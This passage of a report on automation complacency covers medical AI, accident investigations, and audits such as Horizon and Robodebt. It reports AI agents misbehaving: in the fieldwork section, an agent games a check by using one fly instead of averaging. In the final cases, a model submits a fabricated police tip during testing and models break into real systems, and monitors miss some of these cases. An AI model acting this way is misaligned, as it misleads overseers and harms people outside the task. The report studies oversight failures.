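| After AI arrived, done with it | 734 | 25.3 percent |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval, 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 percent lower than before. The researchers suggested that people who become used to relying on AI may be less motivated and focused when they work without it.

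A change of habit seems more plausible than the deskilling mentioned in the title, because three months is a short time for someone who has done 2,000 colonoscopies to lose a skill. A doctor who expects a box to appear around anything suspicious may search the picture less thoroughly, and may keep doing so on days when no boxes appear. This would be a carry-over from complacency, and doctors might be able to correct it quickly once they knew about it. The study did not record where doctors looked, so its data cannot distinguish a change of habit from a loss of skill.

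Something other than AI may also have changed between the two periods the study compared, and it had no group of centres that went without AI throughout. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and critics argued that doctors might have found fewer adenomas simply because they were busier and more tired. The last row of the table gives this objection some support. Even with AI, which usually raises detection in trials, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than before it was introduced. That difference is small enough to be chance, but a heavier workload or a change in the patients would explain both falls, whereas lost skill would mainly affect the examinations without AI.

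### What people say about their own attention

Earl Wiener, co-author of the NASA paper on flight-deck automation, reported in *Complacency: Is the Term Useful for Air Safety?* (1981) that more than half of 100 highly experienced airline captains surveyed considered complacency a leading factor in accidents. The captains were giving their opinions about other people's accidents, and they may have been repeating an explanation already popular in aviation.

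Wiener later surveyed pilots of the Boeing 757, a highly automated airliner for its time. About 55 percent said the automation still surprised them after more than a year of flying the plane. Pilots can be surprised because they watch the automation too little, but Norman would also expect surprises when automation gives its operators poor feedback.

Other questionnaires are meant to identify people prone to complacency. The best known is the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale, which Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman published in 1993. Its items cover attitudes to everyday automation such as cash machines. In the study Gawron describes, people with high scores were worse at monitoring automation, but perhaps only because they were less attentive in general.

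In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) tested ten new questions on 475 people online. The questions formed two scales, one about using automation to reduce workload and one about the need to monitor it. Only the monitoring scale predicted complacency, with a correlation of −0.42. Complacency was measured by what people said they would do in imagined situations, and predictions of real behaviour are likely to be weaker. An employer who used a test with that correlation to divide staff into a more careful and a less careful half would put about 36 percent of them in the wrong half. Such scales are therefore a poor way to choose an overseer, though they may be useful for comparing groups.

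In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. The respondents described 936 tasks and said whether they had thought critically and how much effort it had taken. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those who were more confident in their own ability reported more. Respondents also said their thinking had shifted from producing material to verifying it and fitting it into their work.

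Confidence in the AI may have made people think less, but they may also have judged correctly that some tasks needed little thought. Someone who uses AI to reformat a table, for example, has reason to be confident and little to think about. The researchers did not check the work, so they could not tell whether it contained more mistakes when people reported less critical thinking. They also acknowledged that respondents sometimes confused spending less effort with thinking less critically.

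### Scientists checking an agent's method

Unlike a questionnaire, fieldwork can show what someone would have had to notice. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory that was testing how well AI agents do routine research tasks.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average those figures across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be close to the group average, so the answer fell within the permitted range and the agent passed. The team discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer. An overseer could have found it by reading the agent's records, but not from the output alone.

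Another error was harder to see. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, wanted each video frame of a fly's walk labelled by whether a leg was on the ground or in the air. He checked the data with a simple plot, which should show the left and right front legs moving in opposite phase. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, and an agent that moves data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one frame. The code runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible, so even a careful person using a sensible check could miss the shift.

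Reading everything that AI agents write is seldom practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The messages would take about half an hour to read, which is longer than it would take to look up the answer to most questions of that kind.

The fieldwork documents how such errors go unnoticed, but not how common they are. These scientists were also looking for faults, because their job was to evaluate the agents. A scientist who wanted the fly data for a paper might have accepted the plausible answer. Passi and Singh say that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent, but they did not measure this in the laboratory.

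### Where reports and records disagree

People's accounts of their own attention sometimes match their behaviour fairly well. Automotive Fleet's *Partial Automation Prompts Multitasking in Early Adopters* (2022) describes an IIHS survey in which 42 percent of Tesla Autopilot users and 53 percent of General Motors Super Cruise users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. These answers are consistent with the behaviour that the researchers later recorded in the Tesla study.

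Only 12 percent of people who used Nissan's ProPILOT Assist gave the same answer, but a driver can sincerely believe that a car needs supervision and still pick up a phone. The Volvo system also required hands on the wheel, and some of its drivers were distracted more than 30 percent of the time. The two results come from different drivers and cars, so they do not directly contradict each other.

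The disagreement is clearer where researchers have both kinds of evidence about the same people. In the programming experiment, participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a silent defect, so a survey would have missed most of the problem. Records can also be unreliable measures of attention. The steering sensor registered inattention when drivers were holding the wheel, and an approval log doesn't show whether a developer read a command or pressed the key out of habit.

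Surveys and records cannot establish what causes people to check less, because people and tasks with more automation differ in other ways from those with less, and the systems improve while researchers are studying them. Randomly staggering the introduction of a system would help. Some hospitals could receive an AI for colonoscopy this year and others next year, with every doctor continuing to do some examinations without it. If unassisted detection fell only in the hospitals that had the AI, a general rise in workload could not explain the fall. A second doctor could review recordings of the examinations to find adenomas the first missed, and separate those that appeared on the screen from those the camera never reached.

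## Accident investigations: faults that automation concealed

Accident investigators start with a known failure and can look for the evidence that people had at the time. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which determines the probable causes of accidents, has reconstructed several cases in which automation hid a fault for anywhere from a few seconds to 33 hours.

### A cruise ship 17 miles off course

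On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. The next night it ran aground near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) traces the position error to a loose cable on the roof of the bridge.

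The cable connected the ship's GPS receiver to its antenna. The connection first failed about 52 minutes after departure and failed for good at 13:11, about 33 hours before the grounding. Without satellite signals, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates a ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. The estimate did not allow for wind and current, which pushed the ship west-southwest at an average of about half a mile an hour.

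The autopilot steered by these estimates, keeping the estimated position on the planned route while the ship drifted off course. The receiver marked its positions as invalid, but the autopilot's designers had not programmed it to read that mark. They had assumed that a GPS receiver without a satellite signal would send blank positions or stop sending.

The officers had at least seven ways to check their position.

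| Check | What it seemed to show | Why it did not reveal the error |
|---|---|---|
| Map on the radar display | Ship on course | It used the receiver's estimated position |
| Hourly positions on the paper chart | Ship on course | Officers copied them from the same receiver |
| Autopilot's position alarm | No problem | It compared two estimates based on the same compass and speed data |
| GPS receiver's own warning | Nothing that the officers noticed | It chirped for one second, then showed small letters on a screen in the chart room |
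| Depth alarm | No problem | Its setting was 0 metres instead of the usual 3 |
| Loran-C, a separate radio navigation system | Rough agreement, according to one officer | Nobody compared it with the GPS carefully |
| First buoy on the route | Ship on course | The radar target was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the right one |

The map, the chart and the position alarm showed no sign of the fault. An officer who consulted all three would have found them in agreement, but only because they relied on the same data. The hourly plotting that the captain required was therefore not an independent check, although it looked like one.

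The receiver displayed a warning, the letters "DR" for dead reckoning, for the rest of the voyage. The officers knew what the letters meant and had seen them before, but all of them testified that they had not noticed them on this trip. A log printer at the back of the bridge also repeatedly recorded courses of 197 and 0 degrees while the ship held a course of about 336.

The Loran-C receiver gave the correct position at the grounding site. The chief officer testified that he had compared it with the GPS at 17:00 and 18:00 that day and found their positions about a mile apart. By then the ship must have been well over ten miles off course. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems.

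At about 18:45 the chief officer saw a radar target at the time, bearing and distance he expected for the first buoy. Glare from the setting sun kept him from identifying the target by eye. He told the captain that the ship had passed the buoy, and the captain did not ask whether he had seen it.

The second officer took over at 20:00 and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. Around 20:30 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and are not normally visible from the shipping lane. He acknowledged the reports but took no action. He never saw the second buoy but told the captain that he had, later explaining that he had "checked the GPS and was on track". Shortly after 22:10 a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, and he again took no action. Minutes before the ship grounded at 22:25, it veered unexpectedly,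 and the captain ran to the bridge, set the second radar to 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away.

The second officer had several signs that the ship was in the wrong place but trusted the automated position over all of them, which fits automation bias. The depth alarm might have been harder to dismiss. At its usual setting, it could have sounded up to 40 minutes before the grounding.

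Earlier GPS failures had also made the officers less likely to think of a silent one. Those failures had made the radar map jump about and had usually set off the autopilot's alarm, so a steady map and a quiet alarm seemed to mean that the GPS was working. The NTSB called this "primary/backup inversion", Wiener and Curry's term for relying on a backup alarm and no longer watching the primary indicator.

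The autopilot's manufacturer had foreseen part of the problem. In the manual, it warned of a navigator who "loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system" and suggested automating the supervision as well, as the next stage of development.

### An autopilot at the limit of its control

The NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP, N4522V* (1986) describes an autopilot that had good data, unlike the Royal Majesty's, and corrected for a fault until it could correct no further. On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was cruising at 41,000 feet off California with 274 people aboard when the outermost engine on its right wing lost thrust.

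When an aircraft has more thrust on the left than on the right, its nose swings to the right. The left wing then moves faster through the air and produces more lift, so the aircraft also rolls to the right. The proper correction is left rudder, which swings the nose back. This autopilot could not move the rudder. It could only counter the roll, which it did by turning the control wheel to the left to move panels on the wings.

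This kept the wings nearly level, but the aircraft flew slightly sideways, which added drag and slowed it further. As it slowed, the same movement of the panels produced less force, so the autopilot had to turn the wheel more. The wheel was 7 degrees to the left at 10:12:30, shortly before the engine stopped producing power altogether. It reached about 20 degrees at 10:13:10 and the autopilot's limit of 22.9 degrees at 10:13:43.

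Fifteen seconds later the wings were passing through level and the aircraft was beginning to roll to the right. The captain was concentrating on the falling airspeed. At 10:14:50 he disconnected the autopilot to lower the nose faster, by which time the right wing was 64 degrees down. The aircraft rolled over and dived into cloud, and the pilots lost track of which way up they were. They regained control at about 9,500 feet, less than two and a half minutes after the captain disconnected the autopilot. Two people were seriously injured, and the aircraft had lost large parts of its tail.

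Until the autopilot reached its limit, the pilots could see few signs of trouble besides the falling airspeed. The instrument that shows whether the wings are level looked almost normal, and the heading had changed by only about four degrees. The control wheel's position was the best clue, but it was not part of the captain's usual instrument scan. The NTSB concluded that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Norman criticised this kind of missing feedback.

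For most of the 67 seconds after the autopilot reached its limit, the increasing bank was visible on an instrument right beside the airspeed indicator, but no one read it. A warning that sounded when the wheel passed 15 degrees would have given the captain at least 100 seconds before he disconnected the autopilot, and it would have begun while the wings were still nearly level.

### The test car in Tempe

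On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with experimental self-driving software hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) combines the car's data with video of the operator.

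| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds back braking for one second | Looks up about now |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
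| 0.02 | Gives up control when the operator steers | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because it was not designed to recognize people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time it changed its classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving across the road. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking for false alarms, and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. It had tracked the woman for more than five seconds, without classifying her consistently, before it sounded an alert.

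Uber's software also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever the software was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The braking system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

While the car was moving on public roads, the operator spent 34 percent of her time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. She told investigators that she had been using the car's control tablet just before the crash, but its records show that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her throughout the trip.

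The woman appears on the car's video only about two seconds before the impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggests. The NTSB judged that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The operator therefore missed a visible hazard, and the car gave no warning until it was too late.

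Uber had switched to a single operator in each car, who had to watch both the road and the software, keep her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake, and record unusual events on the tablet. A colleague in the next seat could have shared this work and noticed how often she looked down. The operator had completed this route 73 times with the software driving. Uber had never reprimanded her, and a few months earlier had given her an award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative rather than for attention to the road.

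The NTSB called the operator's prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". The video is better evidence that she was distracted than that automation complacency was the cause, because phones also distract people in ordinary cars. The board also found that Uber had not adequately recognised the risk of automation complacency or developed effective measures against it. This criticism is better supported because it does not depend on why she was distracted. Uber was relying on her to catch the software's failures, so it needed to know whether she was watching.

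### Hands-free driving

The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system. In each, a Ford travelling at more than 70 mph at night hit a stationary vehicle. According to the recorders, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before impact. Three people in the other vehicles died.

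The San Antonio driver had repeatedly looked at the car's central screen. Ford's system used a camera to detect drivers who looked away for too long, but a brief glance at the road reset its timer. A driver could therefore look elsewhere most of the time without getting a warning, much as the Tesla drivers in the IIHS study learned to satisfy the steering sensor. In the Philadelphia crash, the camera could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it.

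Collision Repair Mag quotes the NTSB's finding that the San Antonio driver's distraction resulted from overreliance on the automation. The NTSB also cited overreliance in the Philadelphia crash, but that crash is weaker evidence of it. The driver was under the influence of alcohol, was probably using a phone and was driving 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, any of which could cause a crash in a car with no automation.

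In both cases, a driver ahead of the Ford had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier, so an alert person could see it in time to react. But the car in front may have blocked the Ford driver's view until it swerved, leaving less time. The NTSB also found that the Fords' collision warning and emergency braking probably could not have handled either situation. As in Tempe, the driver had to notice the danger without help from the car.

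### Judging with hindsight

Investigators know where the danger was, so every missed clue can look like carelessness. After the grounding, it was obvious that the red lights were on Nantucket, but the second officer had to interpret them while the map and the chart both showed the ship in the shipping lane. If the only evidence of his complacency is that the ship ran aground, then explaining the grounding by complacency is circular, which is Dekker and Hollnagel's complaint about such explanations. Moray and Inagaki would ask whether an optimal observer would have done better.

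Some of the standards existed before the accidents, which is the best reply to the charge of hindsight. Under the cruise line's written procedures, officers had to call the captain if they failed to sight a navigation mark when expected. In Boeing's training manual, the procedure for losing an engine was to centre the control wheel with the rudder and disengage the autopilot. Uber's rules required the operator to watch the road. Investigators measured her glances over the whole drive, including the parts where nothing went wrong, so the video would have shown her inattention just as clearly if the pedestrian had crossed a minute later.

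Written rules do not settle every case, however. The cruise line did not require its officers to compare the GPS with Loran-C, and the GPS had been reliable for more than three years. Whether they should have compared them anyway depends on the time it took and the risk it reduced. If a comparison took one minute, doing it hourly on the 41-hour voyage would have taken 41 minutes. If the chance of an undetected GPS failure causing a $7 million grounding was only one in 10,000 per voyage, preventing it would have been worth $700 per voyage, without counting the danger to the people aboard. The comparison was probably worthwhile, so by Moray and Inagaki's standard the officers were monitoring too little. But the officers had no good way to estimate the risk used in this calculation.

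The objection also applies to what investigators do with their findings. In 1986 the NTSB gave the China Airlines captain's preoccupation and poor monitoring as the probable cause, and issued no new recommendations. In its 1997 report on the Royal Majesty grounding, it included poor training and design in the probable cause along with the officers' overreliance on automation. It asked manufacturers to build alarms that sound until someone silences them and systems that compare independent position receivers. All three watch officers and the captain had missed the same GPS warning, which is hard to explain as one person's carelessness. Dekker and Hollnagel are right that an investigation should not stop at a label such as complacency, but the Royal Majesty report shows that investigators can use such a label and still look for other causes.

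### The journeys that ended safely

Accident reports cannot show how often equally poor monitoring does no harm, because investigators rarely examine uneventful journeys. The Tempe operator's longest look away from the road came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road, and did not cause an accident. It lasted 26.5 seconds, almost four times as long as any in the final three minutes. The engine that failed on Flight 006 had also lost thrust on two flights earlier that week. Both crews restarted it at a lower altitude and continued, but the report does not establish whether they monitored the autopilot any better than the Flight 006 crew did.

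Investigators can't calculate how much inattention adds to the risk of a crash from crash reports alone. They also need to know how often drivers are inattentive when nothing goes wrong. Suppose they find that the driver was inattentive in 90 of 100 crashes. If drivers are inattentive 30 percent of the time, a minute of inattentive driving is about 21 times as likely to end in a crash as a minute of attentive driving. If drivers are inattentive 90 percent of the time, the risk is the same whether or not they are paying attention.

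Federal data on crashes involving partial automation are probably incomplete. In the BlueCruise investigation, the NTSB found that manufacturers could be slow to learn of these crashes and differed in how they reported them. Better reporting would improve the count, but it would not show how drivers behave on trips without a crash. A company could learn that by reviewing a random sample of video from uneventful trips, recorded by an operator-facing camera like the one in Uber's test car.

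## Public inquiries and audits: harms that surfaced after months or years

The officers of the Royal Majesty discovered their mistake after 33 hours because their ship ran aground. A wrong debt notice or a misleading risk score causes no such obvious event, and organisations have gone on producing them for years. Inquiries can reconstruct these cases from internal documents and sworn testimony, and researchers can sometimes do so by comparing a system's outputs with independent records.

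The table lists five cases. Several dates are approximate because some systems came into use gradually. "Recognition" is the point when a court, a government, a published study or the operator established the problem.

| Case | In use from | First available warning | Recognition | People harmed | What looked good meanwhile | How the problem stayed hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, UK Post Office accounts | 1999 | 2000, complaints of false shortfalls | December 2019, High Court judgment | About 1,000 wrongly prosecuted; many more lost money | Millions of transactions a day, few disputed | Dismissed by the Post Office; cause absent from what branches could see |
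| Robodebt, Australian welfare debts | July 2015 | Late 2014, internal legal advice | November 2019, government stopped the method | About 433,000 | Debts raised and savings forecast | Dismissed |
| US health-risk algorithm | 2013 or earlier | 2013, in hospital records | October 2019, published study | Unknown | Accurate prediction of costs | Absent from single files; unread across the database |
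| Epic's sepsis model | 2018 or earlier | 2018, in hospital records | June 2021, published evaluation | Unknown | Developer's accuracy figures | Unread |
| False police tip from an AI agent | 18 July 2026 | Same night, in test logs | 28 September 2026 by Anthropic; 7 October by police | None known | None known | Unread |

These dates include two kinds of delay: the time it took to discover a problem and the time it took to admit it. Government lawyers raised the problem with Robodebt before the scheme began, and staff at the Post Office and its supplier knew of errors in Horizon long before 2019. In both cases, most of the delay came between discovering the problem and admitting it. In the two medical cases, there is no sign that the people in charge knew of the problem until researchers investigated.

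Horizon and Robodebt are good evidence of how institutions delay recognising harm. But neither was a highly competent system, so they do little to show that excellent performance leads people to stop checking.

### Horizon: warnings the Post Office dismissed

In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Most branches are run by self-employed subpostmasters. At the end of each accounting period, Horizon calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold, and the subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count came up short, the Post Office demanded that the subpostmaster pay the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting.

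One of the faults could make a branch appear short when no money was missing. In 2015 a subpostmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, was transferring £8,000 in cash to a smaller outreach branch. The screen did not clear when she confirmed the transfer, so she kept pressing the key, and Horizon recorded the money four times. Its records showed that the outreach branch had received £32,000, which left the branch £24,000 short. Fujitsu then found 112 such duplicates in 88 branches over about five years, most of which someone had already corrected.

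Subpostmasters could see a shortfall but usually not its cause, because Fujitsu had the detailed records. Helpline staff told some callers that nobody else was having the problem. In *We apologise unreservedly*, Post Office chair Nigel Railton admits that the organisation "did not listen to postmasters".

The Post Office had repeated warnings about Horizon. In an early civil case, a computer expert reported that a branch's Horizon equipment was defective, and the Post Office settled and carried on as before. In 2009, the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters. In 2013, a lawyer advising the Post Office warned that its main expert witness had not told courts about bugs he knew of. After 555 subpostmasters sued, the High Court ruled in December 2019 that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls.

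According to the BBC's *Five things we now know about the Post Office scandal*, the public inquiry's chair, retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, concluded that Post Office staff, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the version of Horizon in use until 2010 could make errors. Yet the organisation "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He was also satisfied that a number of employees at Fujitsu and the Post Office knew of bugs in the version that followed.

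The Post Office often defended Horizon by its scale, pointing to thousands of branches and millions of transactions a day. But even a very low error rate would not have made its accusations safe if theft was also rare. Suppose Horizon produced a false shortfall in one of every 10,000 monthly branch accounts. With 11,500 branches, that would be about 14 false shortfalls a year. If another 14 subpostmasters a year stole enough to leave a similar gap, half of the people with a shortfall would be innocent. To judge how likely it was that a shortfall meant theft, the Post Office needed to compare the rate of software errors with the rate of theft.

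When prosecuted, some subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge, and each plea was mistaken for further proof that the accounts were right. English courts also presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and defendants without access to Fujitsu's records had little chance of doing so.

About 1,000 subpostmasters were wrongfully prosecuted, according to The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, published in July 2025, covers what happened to them and compensation. The inquiry's *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) lists serious illness, alcohol addiction and bankruptcy among the consequences. The BBC's *Post Office scandal had 'disastrous' impact on victims* reports that at least 59 people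 contemplated suicide, ten of whom attempted it, and that more than 13 people may have killed themselves.

### Robodebt: debts that people could not contest

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and relied on income averaging, which spread a person's annual income from tax records evenly over the year's 26 fortnights.

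For example, a woman might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, A$26,000 in all, and then lose her job. She claims benefits for the other half and truthfully reports no income. Averaging assigns her A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income, so the scheme raises a debt. The method is reliable only for people whose earnings hardly vary, but people who move in and out of work are the most likely to claim benefits.

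Officials had long used mismatches with tax records as leads, but staff normally looked into a case before raising a debt. Robodebt cut out most of that work and left the recipient to explain the mismatch. If the recipient did not reply, or could not supply the evidence, the system used the average. The number of cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week.

*Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's banking regulator, APRA, notes that the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 financial year. Recipients might therefore need payslips from an employer they had left five years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes people who could not respond to the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. It adds that the markers on their records meant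 to protect vulnerable people often lapsed. Counting successful challenges would have badly understated the errors, as counting appeals would in the claims office.

People who challenged a debt often won, but these wins changed little for anyone else. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against income averaging. Their first-tier decisions did not bind the department in other cases, so the government could cancel one person's debt and keep using the method. Because it did not appeal, no higher tribunal had the chance to give a more prominent ruling.

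The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records that public criticism was already heavy by the end of 2016, almost three years before the government stopped raising debts from averages alone. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that depended on averaging. *Accountability and justice*, a paper calling for a royal commission, puts the number affected at about 433,000 people, with debts totalling A$1.73 billion, or roughly A$4,000 each. The Prime Minister of Australia's statement *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* refers to more than 500,000 victims, but it came from a government criticising its predecessor.

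The way Robodebt's success was measured helped to protect the scheme. Ministers wanted savings, and wrong debts counted towards the forecast just as correct ones did, so overcharging people made the figures look better. In the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes remarked on how little interest there seemed to have been in the scheme's legality, and on how far public servants went to oblige ministers seeking savings.

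Opacity cannot explain the delay, because the lawyers who objected in 2014 did not need to see any code, and anyone with payslips and a calculator could have shown that a debt was wrong.

### An algorithm that predicted the wrong thing well

The next case is closer to the problem of highly competent AI because the system did its assigned task well. Many US health systems use commercial software to identify candidates for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) analysed the records of about 50,000 patients at a large teaching hospital to examine one widely used product.

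The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost, with about equal accuracy for Black and white patients. But the hospital used cost as a proxy for how much care each patient needed. Black patients cost about $1,800 less a year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm therefore underestimated the needs of patients who had trouble getting treatment.

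Among patients whose scores were just high enough for automatic referral to the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that closing this gap would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically referred from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The illness counts include only diagnosed illnesses, and people who see doctors less often have fewer of theirs diagnosed, so the true gap may have been wider.

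The software sent doctors a larger group of patients with lower scores to consider for the programme. Doctors were supposed to add their judgement, but their decisions corrected only a small part of the bias. Reading each file more carefully might not have helped much, because the score and the list of illnesses in a single file would look reasonable together. The pattern appeared only when someone compared many patients with the same score, so an overseer could have read every file assigned to her and missed it. The hospital already had the data to check whether equally scored patients were equally ill, but the usual accuracy test did not require that comparison.

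The study did not count how many patients lost help or became sicker as a result. Its often-quoted figure of 200 million is an industry estimate of how many Americans such tools cover each year. Correcting the problem was fairly quick once someone had found it. The developer confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients and tried a version that predicted health as well as cost. This version reduced the bias by 84 percent, by the researchers' measure.

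### The sepsis alarm

Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a major supplier of hospital record software, to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

The Michigan team measured the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't. Guessing would give 0.5. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 in its own documents, but the Michigan team got 0.63. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 18 percent of all hospital stays and still missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis.

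The patients the model missed were not necessarily harmed, because doctors recognised many cases unaided. For the same reason, the model's correct alerts were often redundant. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, one for every 38 hospital stays it flagged. Staff who worked through that many alerts would have had reason to dismiss them, but the study did not measure whether they did.

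Part of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may come from how each defined sepsis and its timing. The model's inputs included signs that a doctor already suspected an infection, such as an order for antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the original model's AUC was much higher when they included scores from after treatment began, and fell to about 0.5 when they counted only earlier scores. A model can thus score well by agreeing with doctors who have already noticed the problem, while adding almost nothing when a warning would be useful.

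These results apply to the original model. Epic overhauled it in 2022, as Ross reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* on the health news site STAT. The company changed its definition of sepsis and recommended that hospitals train the new version on their own patients before using it. Even the original score could be useful when its alerts went to pharmacists as well as doctors. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration…* (Tarabichi and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial of this arrangement in an Ohio emergency department. Patients whose alerts staff could see got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others.

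The sepsis model's AUC was 0.63, too low for its competence to have made users complacent. Hospitals that relied on it had trusted a performance figure from its developer. Each hospital could have compared the model's scores with its own sepsis cases, but this evidence went unexamined until an outside check.

### A false tip to the police

Evidence of an AI agent's error can go unnoticed in its logs for months, as a 2026 case shows, even though detailed logs should make such errors easier to find than Horizon's. On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set it to generate and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), and one of those pages had a tip form.

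The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, but the page contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) quotes the company as saying that those instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

The harm was small because the police system marked the tip as spam and no detective acted on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the incident on 9 October along with other unintended actions on real websites, describes the impact of all these cases as minimal. Nothing published so far contradicts that, though in Philadelphia the police's own precautions limited the damage. A tip that reached an investigator might have wasted a few hours or,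 at worst, drawn suspicion to someone who lived on the street it named.

In this case, the delay matters more than the damage. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic replied that it had notified them as soon as it finished its technical review, but the police say it had shut down the test on the day it found the tip. Sending a short warning that same day would have taken little effort.

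Novaknown adds that Anthropic had been reviewing old test logs since July, starting with cybersecurity tests and leaving those it considered less risky until later. That was a sensible order, so 72 days is not in itself proof of complacency. But even prompt log reviews cannot stop an agent from submitting a form, because they happen afterwards. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is satisfied that its monitoring can catch such behaviour.

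The volume of logs also limits how much people can review. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an earlier search for cases in which its models had broken into real computer systems during tests. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts and helped find three cases. It overlooked a set of transcripts that included a fourth case, from January. Staff came across that set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator.

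Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. At a minute each, a person would need about 4,000 working years to read them. A first automated scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but four known cases are a small test of a search method. If the cases were independent, a method that finds only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in 20. They probably weren't independent, since all four came from tests built by the same partner. Less serious incidents, such as a false tip, may also be harder to recognise.

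### Normalisation of deviance

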